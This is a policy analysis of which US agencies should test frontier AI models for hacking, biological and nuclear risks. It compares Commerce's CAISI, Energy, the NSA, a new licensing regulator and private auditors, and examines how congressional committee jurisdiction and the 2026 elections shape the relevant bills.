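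The FRONTIER Act uses few of these tools. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. Congress could require Senate confirmation, which would at least let senators question a nominee in public.

A legal duty to publish may do more for a regulator's independence than protecting its director from removal. When officials told CAISI in June to stop releasing its evaluations, the center had no legal duty to release them. A law could require it to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The White House could still replace the director, but the new director would have the same duty, and outsiders would notice a missed deadline.

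An agency can also do useful safety work when the president can fire its head at will. AP compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The agency is part of the Transportation Department, and its administrator never had the protection from being fired that FTC commissioners lost. But AI was often a matter of presidential politics in 2026, which is seldom true of car crash results.

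### Objections to building a regulator

Critics of a new regulator say it would take years to build. Congress would have to pass a law, the president would have to find leaders, and the agency would have to hire staff and write rules that companies could challenge in court. Meanwhile, developers would release several generations of frontier models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later, even though it took over staff and powers from existing regulators.

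Supporters can answer that testing doesn't have to wait for the new agency, because CAISI and the NSA could continue their work until the agency was ready to take over some of it. Any plan that gives the government new powers also faces delay, and choosing an existing department doesn't save much time if the office inside it has to start from nothing. The FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* finds that the bill establishes the responsible office in a single line of its definitions.

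A new agency would also have to compete for evaluators, who are already scarce. If it hired ten of CAISI's best people, CAISI would be weaker and the new agency still wouldn't be ready. Congress could avoid this by moving all of CAISI into the new agency. It could also exempt the agency from the ordinary federal pay scale, as it has done for several financial regulators, although even those salaries would be far below what AI companies offer.

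A new regulator also risks duplicating tests that CAISI, the NSA, NNSA, private firms and the AI companies already run. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing plays when the largest companies are also being encouraged to hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government tester has access to secrets and doesn't need the company's business. But if a new agency were added to the existing ones, developers would have another set of questions to answer and officials would be more likely to disagree.

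Putting someone in charge of the existing agencies can fix scattered responsibility, as long as the other agencies have to cooperate. Supporters of a new agency usually argue that it would solve this problem. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made that argument about online scams in 2026, saying that "everyone is working on it from a different angle" and that no agency owns the problem. The House panel that heard her approved a task force led by the FTC, not a new agency.

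The objection about industry capture is harder to answer. A regulator that deals with only a handful of AI companies would see the same lawyers and engineers every week, and many of its employees would have worked for those companies or hope to work for them. If its budget came from their fees, as in ControlAI's plan, a long pause in releases could cost it money. Large companies may also welcome expensive licensing rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Critics of Altman's 2023 testimony accused him of wanting licensing for that reason.

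Congress could reduce these risks by barring senior staff from working for a regulated company for some years after they leave, and by setting fees that don't depend on how many models the agency approves. Requiring licenses for only the most capable models would spare small companies. But strict employment rules would make hiring harder, because experienced evaluators mostly come from AI companies and may want to go back. Existing agencies have this problem too. CAISI has hired from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has far less power than a licensing agency would have to make companies cooperate.

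### Moving CAISI instead

Several members of Congress have looked for a cheaper option that keeps CAISI but changes its place in the government. In April 2024 four senators had already listed Commerce as one of several possible hosts for a separate AI office, and by the end of that year they had settled on it. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which Senators Angus King and Maggie Hassan cosponsored, would have created the office inside Commerce.

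The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan prepared in June 2026, would apply the same idea to CAISI. According to Transformer, the draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and would authorize $100 million for it. CAISI would license and oversee the private organizations that audit AI developers. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws, and the sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it as separate bills.

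The transfer would bring CAISI closer to the secretary and give it some authority over auditors. It would also make the center less appealing to companies, which like dealing with a measurement agency that can't punish them. CAISI would become only modestly more independent. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department split the agency that handled both offshore leasing and safety inspections into separate bureaus under the same secretary, which gave the inspectors their own managers and budget. CAISI already has its own staff, and most of the interference in 2026 came from officials above NIST, who would still be above CAISI after the move.

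The more cautious AI Security and Innovation Act would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and provides for a study of whether to move it to another agency within Commerce or make it a separate agency of the department. Under the House Science Committee's text, the secretary "may" conduct the study "as the Secretary determines appropriate," so a secretary who liked the present arrangement could skip it. The text covers only relocation within Commerce, so the study wouldn't have to consider any other department.

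Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that some House members had privately considered moving CAISI to Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department to get it away from Commerce's growth mission. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon has expertise in military uses of AI, and the State Department has expertise in diplomacy.

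Moving testing to Energy, the Pentagon or State would mostly replace one conflict of interest with another. Energy is the AI companies' partner and the Pentagon is their customer. State has the smallest stake of the three, though its diplomats help American companies win business abroad. It could be a good place to negotiate joint tests with Britain, but it has no laboratories or evaluators to run them.

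The president could control CAISI in any of these departments. The White House also doesn't have to wait for Congress before making changes. Its October plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials into White House offices, which Reuters reported citing The Information, required no new law.

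## One lead agency with several specialist testers

Several agencies could test the same model, each for the danger it understands best. The NSA knows about foreign hackers and NNSA knows about warheads, and moving CAISI to another department wouldn't give its staff that knowledge. Testing by several agencies would also require someone to combine the results and someone to decide what to do about them.

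Officials often describe such arrangements loosely, but a lead agency is different from a coordinating body or a list of participants. It has the job by law or presidential order and answers for the result. It can decide which tests a model needs, set the schedule and write the final finding, but it usually can't command the agencies that help it. For example, the commerce secretary can't order NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, to grade an answer by a certain date, because the two departments have no common boss except the president.

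A coordinating body is a group of agencies with a chair who can call meetings and take disagreements to the president, but the members keep their own staff and powers. A list of participants only records who is involved and gives none of them a duty to act. Unless Congress has given someone power over companies, they can ignore all three arrangements.

### How the work was divided, 2024–2026

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, divided testing by specialty. It made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the companies' main contact for voluntary tests. The NSA was to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

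Commerce and Energy had signed an agreement earlier that year to test advanced models together, which they announced on October 30. One of its main aims was to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). The two departments published nearly identical announcements that differ on who would help whom. In Energy's version, the agreement lets Energy and its laboratories lend their expertise to NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, it lets NIST lend its expertise to Energy and the laboratories. Help could go in both directions, but since each department presents itself as the one giving it, they probably haven't settled who is in charge.

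On November 20, 2024, the institute set up the TRAINS task force, which it chaired. The other members were the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and Energy, which brought ten of its national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The members planned to develop new evaluation methods, assess risks jointly and red-team models, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

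TRAINS is a coordinating body whose chair has little power over its members. They agreed to "lend" experts and equipment, but they can decline any request. The announcement also mentions no funding, which a laboratory would need before its scientists could spend weeks testing a model.

Outsiders can see little of what the TRAINS task force has produced, which makes it hard to cite as evidence that this kind of cooperation works. In March 2026, NIST was still describing the task force's goals to outside advisers. CAISI built some of the private benchmarks for its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation with other federal agencies. That may have been the task force's work, but the agencies could have cooperated without it. TRAINS may have done more than the public record shows, because most results from company models are confidential.

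The Trump administration at first kept Commerce as the lead agency. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave Commerce's CAISI the lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, with help from agencies that know about weapons and hacking. Nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involve Commerce, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. But the recommendations don't oblige other departments to lend their experts.

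In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum behind the 2024 division of work, along with "associated guidance." The new memorandum is addressed to 15 senior officials, not including the commerce secretary. The Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI for national security. Those two, along with Energy and the NSA, also had to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-team exercises. Other officials had to plan an "AI test range" for national security uses, which depends on funding from Congress.

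Most of this concerns models that soldiers and intelligence officers will use. Testing whether a military planning model is reliable is different from testing whether a public model would help a terrorist. The new memorandum therefore removed the old division of dangerous-capability testing among agencies without a comparable replacement, unless its classified annex contains one. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed a few days earlier, fills the gap only for hacking. For pathogens, chemicals and nuclear weapons, the agencies seem to depend on whatever remains of the cooperation they began in 2024.

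The memorandum mentions neither TRAINS nor the Commerce-Energy agreement, so both may still exist. TRAINS has had another problem because the White House told its chair, CAISI, to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a more powerful coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, which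 have most of the civilian testing experience, though Commerce Secretary Lutnick joined a discussion of the tests in November.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started the 120 days it has to report, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), so its report is due around February 12, 2027. Under the charter, the Force will reportedly advise on standards for advanced models and on whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches, among other subjects. It will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). Agencies could use that advice at once, but it would not give them the powers they lack.

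At the October meeting, the members asked the president's council of science advisers to report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the council will look at cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, and the control of models. The list doesn't mention nuclear weapons by name.

Since then the Force has worked mostly on incidents rather than tests before release. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. On November 12 the members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's and coordinate prosecutions, according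 to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

The Force can't give companies orders, although Clayton compared the government to a police officer on October 17, when he said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Its advantage over TRAINS is in dealing with other agencies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), so Clayton could ask the president to make NNSA finish a test on time. CAISI's director would have had to ask the head of NIST, who would have had to ask the commerce secretary.

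Representative Lori Trahan objects that the Force has no strategy backed by Congress. That is a fair concern about whether the Force will last, since Trump could dissolve it as easily as he replaced Biden's memorandum. But it may still be able to coordinate tests while he supports it.

### A contractor-run laboratory or private auditors

The specialists could also work outside the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory that Commerce would fund and an outside contractor would run. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, has the same legal form, and so do many of Energy's laboratories. The main advantage is that a contractor doesn't have to follow the pay cap that applies to most government employees. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice that cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times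 the cap. A contractor could also offer researchers the freedom to publish.

A small version of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation's example for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, a defense-funded center with a staff of roughly 700 and a budget of about $130 million. CAISI would oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it.

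This would give Commerce more evaluators, but not the secrets that other departments hold. The Federation expects the laboratory to do much of its work without classified information, though some staff would need clearances to check whether a model leaks it. They would still need someone at NNSA to supply the right answers. Commerce might also struggle to supervise the laboratory. Federal rules require it to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, but CAISI has a staff of about 30, and the laboratory would be more than 20 times as large if it were the size of the Software Engineering Institute. The laboratory would also share Commerce's conflict of interest, because the Federation wants it to support AI exports as well as look for security risks.

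Commerce would have to show that no existing institution can do the job. Energy's laboratories are the obvious candidates. The Federation responds that their AI work mostly aims at scientific discovery. That's true of much of it, but Commerce could pay a team at one of the laboratories to test models. This might produce results sooner than a new center would, because recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement.

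Using private auditors would leave even more of the work outside government. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would impose heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have an Under Secretary license the auditors, while the draft Great American AI Act would give that job to CAISI. Under either proposal, whoever oversees the auditors would work for the commerce secretary.

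An overseer who only reads audit reports sees only what the auditors chose to include. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 whose inspectors recheck a sample of public company audits. An AI overseer could similarly repeat some of an auditor's tests, but that takes evaluators, computers and access to the model, which are most of what a government tester needs. Auditors could therefore reduce the number of tests the government runs, but the government would still need a good tester. Private auditors would also lack access to government secrets, so they could check whether a company tested hacking honestly but would have to send a model's worrying answer about nuclear weapons to NNSA.

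### One model under four leads

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in 30 days and keep it on its own servers. In early tests, the model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It helps a novice with some steps of growing a dangerous virus but gives bad advice on others. When an evaluator asks about warhead design, its answer includes a claim that isn't in any textbook.

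Commerce would lead much as it does now, through voluntary tests. CAISI gets a version of the model with reduced safeguards and can measure its hacking ability, but it needs the NSA to judge how much this adds to what foreign hackers can already do. It sends the biology questions to specialists at the National Institutes of Health or a national laboratory. The nuclear answer is harder to hand over. CAISI's evaluator normally lacks the clearance to judge it, and if it is correct, the evaluator may have Restricted Data on an unclassified computer. Emailing it to NNSA would make the problem worse. NNSA would probably want to question the model in its own secure facility, so the company would have to agree to a second set of tests.

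No law requires NNSA to finish by day 30. If it is late, CAISI can send the company only the other two results, and the company can release the model on schedule. Even if all three results are alarming, the company doesn't have to delay the release. The commerce secretary might use export controls, as Lutnick did in June, but nothing requires him to read the results first.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put Energy in charge, so the nuclear answer would stay within the department. An NNSA expert with a Q clearance could judge whether the claim is a secret or nonsense. Laboratory biologists could work on the virus advice, perhaps with help from Homeland Security on foreign weapons programs. The hacking result would still have to go to the NSA, which the energy secretary can't command.

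Energy's clearance problem arises when the tests end. The developer must get a formal report, but most of its engineers aren't cleared to read the part about the warhead. NNSA would have to write them a version that lists topics to block, as it did when Anthropic built its classifier. The bill would bar the company from deploying the model if it skipped the tests. Once it has taken part, though, it could release the model however badly the tests went, and the bill doesn't require anyone to stop it.

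The NSA would be quickest at testing the model's hacking, because its specialists can compare the model's attacks with those of foreign hackers without asking another department for help. But Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking, so it doesn't require anyone to test what the model knows about biological viruses or nuclear warheads. An evaluator who wanted to test those too would need to find a willing biologist and an NNSA expert. The Defense Department can certify its own people to see Restricted Data, but a hacking specialist with access still doesn't know how a warhead works. If the model had done slightly worse at hacking, it would have fallen below the threshold and left the program before anyone examined the other two dangers.

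The company may learn little about its model from the NSA, since the director decides what to share. Designation also doesn't delay the release unless the company agrees to wait.

A new regulator with licensing power would at first hand over the most testing to others, because it would have few specialists of its own. It would need the NSA, the NNSA and a biology laboratory to run tests, and its reviewers would need clearances to read the results. If it refused a license because of the warhead answer, it might have to defend the refusal in court with evidence that the company's lawyers couldn't read.

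The regulator does have to decide, however, and the company can't release the model until it does. When NNSA is late, the delay now falls on the company, which will complain. But to protect companies from endless reviews, Congress might count a model as approved if the regulator hasn't decided within 30 days. Then a model would again be released untested if a specialist took too long.

### Who has to answer for the result

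A different lead agency would hand off different tests, but it would still have to hand off some. Even Energy, which needs the least help with nuclear questions, has to ask the NSA about hacking. That is a good reason to let specialists run the tests they know, whichever agency leads.

Supporters of dividing the work this way tend to overlook that if each agency tests only its own subject, nobody checks its results. Only NNSA judges the answer about the warhead. The hypothetical model might also be more dangerous than any of the three results suggests, for example if it could steal the laboratory records it needs to correct its own bad advice about the virus.

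Even naming a lead department may not make clear who is responsible. After the Fable affair, Commerce officials gave different accounts of which of their own offices had evaluated the risk. The law or order would have to name an official to sign the finding.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the four senators suggested as a model in 2024, handles disagreements between agencies better than the AI arrangements do, because somebody has to make a decision by a known date. The Treasury secretary chairs the committee and picks a lead agency for each case. The Director of National Intelligence must analyze the threat from a purchase within 30 days. The committee has 45 days for its review and usually another 45 if it opens an investigation. If it sends the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

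Officials could apply the same method to AI models. The NSA, NNSA and a biology team would each have to give the lead agency a written conclusion by, say, day 20. The lead agency would have to treat a missing conclusion as an unresolved risk. A named official would then sign a joint finding that considers the dangers together and states what the government will do, even if it plans to do nothing. The specialists should be able to attach their own conclusions unedited, because a lead agency that wants a quiet release could otherwise soften them.

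The lead agency needs to read the testers' conclusions, keep to a schedule and work well with companies. It needs some staff with security clearances, but it doesn't need to hold the most sensitive secrets itself, which weakens the case for choosing a lead based on the secrets it holds.

Critics can reply that the foreign investment committee works because the president can block a purchase, which gives buyers a reason to wait. A company in a voluntary program can release its model on day 30 whatever the testers find. That limits what deadlines can achieve, but they would still bind the agencies, and the company and the president would know the specialists' findings before the release. The president could impose such deadlines by order, without Congress. A later president could cancel them just as easily, so a lasting arrangement needs a statute that names the lead agency.

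## How congressional committees shape the choice of agency

Nearly every bill in Congress goes first to a committee, whose chair can hold it back. If a bill names an agency as lead tester, that choice helps determine which committee receives it. Sponsors know this when they write their bills, so the choice between Commerce, Energy and the NSA may depend partly on who chairs which committee, whatever each agency's merits as a tester.

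### How a bill gets to its committee

Congress refers bills to the committees with authority over their subjects. House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV list the subjects each standing committee covers. In the House, the Speaker refers each bill, usually on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on procedure. The Speaker names one committee as primary, sends the bill to any others whose subjects it covers, and can set deadlines for them. In the Senate, a bill normally goes only to the committee that handles its main subject.

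Neither rule mentions AI. One House Judiciary subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. But *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page document from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists the subcommittee's subjects as the courts, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology. A testing bill therefore goes either to the committee that oversees the agency it names or to the one that handles the kind of business it regulates.

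The table lists the main committees for each candidate agency. The last column gives the appropriations subcommittee that writes the agency's budget. The House and Senate subcommittees have nearly the same name.

| Agency or office | House committee | Senate committee | Appropriations subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Commerce, Justice, Science |
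| Commerce's export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Energy's civilian laboratories | Science for research; Energy and Commerce for the department's general management | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Water Development |
| NNSA | Armed Services | Armed Services | Energy and Water Development |
| NSA | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence | Defense |
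| Homeland Security, including CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |

No single committee oversees the Commerce Department in either chamber. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees NIST, but the Banking Committee oversees export controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Congressmember’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee covers interstate commerce and consumer protection, so it gets many bills that regulate companies, even when the regulator would be part of the Commerce Department. Moving CAISI out of NIST could therefore weaken the House Science Committee's authority over the center.

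Appropriations subcommittees also have a stake in the choice, because each divides a fixed sum among the agencies it funds. Commerce, Justice, Science has to weigh CAISI against the FBI and NASA, while Energy and Water Development would weigh a testing program against nuclear weapons and the Army's dams. Moving the program from NIST to Energy would shift its cost from the first subcommittee to the second. The chair of the first might welcome that, even if the chair of the committee that oversees NIST fought to keep authority over the program.

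### Does jurisdiction decide where testing goes?

People who believe that it does reason roughly as follows:

1. Members prefer to give a new task to an agency that their own committee oversees, because they can then supervise the work and take credit for it.
2. Chairs resist giving the task to an agency that another committee oversees.
3. A bill seldom passes against the wishes of the chair who controls it.
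4. So testing will tend to end up with an agency that a powerful committee already oversees.

The third premise is mostly right, because a committee chair sets the agenda and decides which bills reach a vote, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Party leaders can bypass the committee and bring a bill to the floor, and a majority of House members can force a vote by signing a petition, but neither happens often.

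Six bills provide a rough test of the first premise. For each bill, the table lists the agency it would use, the committee that received it, and its status in early December 2026.

| Bill | Agency | Committee | Sponsors on that committee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy | Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Manchin, its chair at the time, and Murkowski | Died when that Congress ended |
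| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | House Science | Obernolte | Approved by the committee in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, through a new under secretary | House Energy and Commerce | Obernolte and Trahan | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce and the NSA | House Energy and Commerce; House Intelligence | Gottheimer, on Intelligence | Introduced in November |
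| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Senate Commerce | Neither | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | House Homeland Security | Neither | In committee |

The first four examples at least partly fit the pattern of lawmakers choosing agencies that their own committees oversee. Manchin and Murkowski chose the Department of Energy, which their committee oversees. Obernolte, who chairs the House Science subcommittee on research and technology (Axios, 2025), would give CAISI a permanent place in law.

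ExecutiveGov reports that the House Homeland Security Committee is promoting four bills on the defense of computer networks, all of which would give tasks to the department it oversees. One would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, with no power to regulate. Another would help CISA recruit AI specialists from the national laboratories, universities and companies. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, cosponsors a third. None of these bills would have CISA examine frontier models before release, but the new specialists and board would give it a better claim to that job later.

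This pattern could arise even if members aren't trying to protect their committees' jurisdiction. They often ask for seats on committees whose work interests them, and then spend years hearing from the same agencies. In 2023, Manchin's committee heard Energy officials describe their supercomputers and laboratories. He could have come to believe that Energy was the best host, and that belief would have led to the same bill as a desire to protect jurisdiction.

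### Why an Energy bill went to Senate Commerce

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would run the tests, but the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Congress's published record gives no reason, but the Senate's rules suggest one. Under Rule XXV, the commerce committee handles interstate commerce, the regulation of consumer products and services, technology policy, and standards and measurement. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee handles subjects such as energy policy, energy research and civilian nuclear power. The bill is mainly about companies that deploy AI systems and has little to do with energy, so its predominant subject belongs to the commerce committee. Manchin and Murkowski's bill was mainly about the department's own research, which made it a natural fit for the energy committee.

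Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of agency would also have done little to expand their own committees' jurisdiction. Both serve on the Judiciary Committee and on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and neither sat on Commerce or on Energy and Natural Resources when they introduced the bill. Hawley had served on the energy committee in the previous Congress, so he may have known the laboratories well. If the senators had wanted more jurisdiction for their committees, Homeland Security was the obvious department to choose. Hawley already oversees a subcommittee on disaster management, and in September 2026 he told OpenAI that the subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

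Senator Mark Warner is another exception. He is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, but he wants NIST to lead model testing. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, although neither sat on the committee that oversees it.

Committee jurisdiction is a poor guide to which agency sponsors will propose, but it may still help predict what happens to their bills. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give Energy a job that CAISI now does, and it is before the committee that oversees CAISI. The Rio Times lists Maria Cantwell as that committee's likely chair from January. In 2024, when she last chaired it, the committee approved her bill to establish the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in law as part of NIST. She could change her mind, but a sponsor who wants Energy to lead would benefit from consulting her first.

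Committees have protected NIST before. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed moving its Computer Security Division to the new Department of Homeland Security. The House Science Committee recommended keeping the division at NIST, and Congress did. The committee may have wanted to preserve its jurisdiction, but it may also have worried that companies, which adopted NIST's security standards by choice, might trust them less if they came from a security department.

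### Splitting the Great American AI Act

The referral rules complicated Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act in 2026. The 269-page text covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. If they had filed it as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

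Eight referrals are a problem even when most chairs like the bill. If each committee independently had a 70 percent chance of finishing its part before the session ends, the chance that all eight would finish is under 6 percent. The real odds are better because the Speaker can set deadlines and committees sometimes give up their turn, but one determined chair can still delay the bill by months.

The sponsors broke the draft into 11 bills. Saxena says both that all 11 cleared House Science in July and that each went to the committee in charge of its subject, so it isn't clear how many House Science handled. In June, Roll Call reported the approval of the CAISI bill and several other AI bills. By September 17, none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte said they might be combined again for a vote in December and called the process "frustratingly slow."

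The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November.

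Splitting the draft also separated the testers from the regulators. The June draft would have had CAISI license the private auditors of AI companies. After the split, that job went to the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, while the House Science bill kept CAISI as a center for testing and research. Jurisdiction may have been the reason, though no one has said so publicly. If the FRONTIER Act had rewritten CAISI's duties, House Science would have had a strong claim to review it too, and leaving CAISI out avoided that. If so, the referral rules helped produce a regulator with no formal link to the government's evaluators.

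The CAISI bill and the FRONTIER Act can now pass separately. The CAISI bill alone would give the country a permanent tester, but no one would have to act on its findings. If only the FRONTIER Act became law, the country would have a regulator that might need to borrow its technical staff.

### The annual defense bill

Members who can't get their own committee to act often try to add their proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Armed Services committees write most of it, but they include material from other committees when the chairs agree. This favors the Pentagon as the testing agency, because the Armed Services committees can give it a task without another committee's permission. The act for fiscal 2026, for example, directed the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses.

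The AI provisions Lau and colleagues describe from November's talks over the fiscal 2027 act concern chip exports to China, not model testing. One would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them by Chinese companies. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions. Negotiators could still add a testing provision to the final text, but it would need similar backing, which no testing bill has yet won.

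Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats have since elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. But Republicans decide what reaches the floor until January, so his new post will help him more if he has to reintroduce the bill.

### What the November elections changed

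Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Every bill that hasn't passed by January 3 will die, including the five in the table above that are still pending. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the new Speaker, probably Jeffries, will refer the House bills to committees again. When sponsors reintroduce a bill, they can choose a different agency or redraft the bill so that it goes to a friendlier committee.

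Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is in line to chair the House Science Committee, which oversees almost all federal research. Her three legislative priorities are AI, quantum technology and fusion, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She also wants laws to be "more prescriptive" about how agencies spend their money, because the administration has withheld science funds. A CAISI bill written that way might specify what the center must publish and when.

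Trahan has begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act for a Democratic House. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19 she released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text hadn't appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models, Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico. None of these changes would take the job away from Commerce. Obernolte hadn't signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

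She could do that in the House, where Democrats will have more votes than they need. In the Senate they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in some AI issues to create openings for legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A bill that loses Obernolte's support may also lose other Republicans whose votes it needs later.

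Control of Congress lets Democrats hold hearings and investigate companies even if Trump vetoes their bills, as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* points out. Lofgren could ask why CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, and the intelligence committees could ask how many models the NSA has reviewed. The answers would help members decide which agency should test the models. The same article reports that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. His proposal faces a special difficulty because no committee chair already oversees the proposed agency, and several could lose authority to it.

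### The dispute over a select committee

As early as February 2025, Obernolte wanted the House to set up a select committee on AI, which is a committee created for a particular subject, often for a limited time. He told Axios that existing committees were pushing back because they feared losing jurisdiction, which he said he didn't want to take from them. AI bills could still go to two or three of those committees, and the select committee would only be a "nucleus" to get legislation started.

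Democrats have since had the same argument among themselves. In September 2026, Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each asked for a bipartisan Senate panel. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wrote that the panel would "complement, not displace" the existing committees. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel. A month later, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The Semafor report is better evidence for the second premise than any of the bills because it includes the motive.

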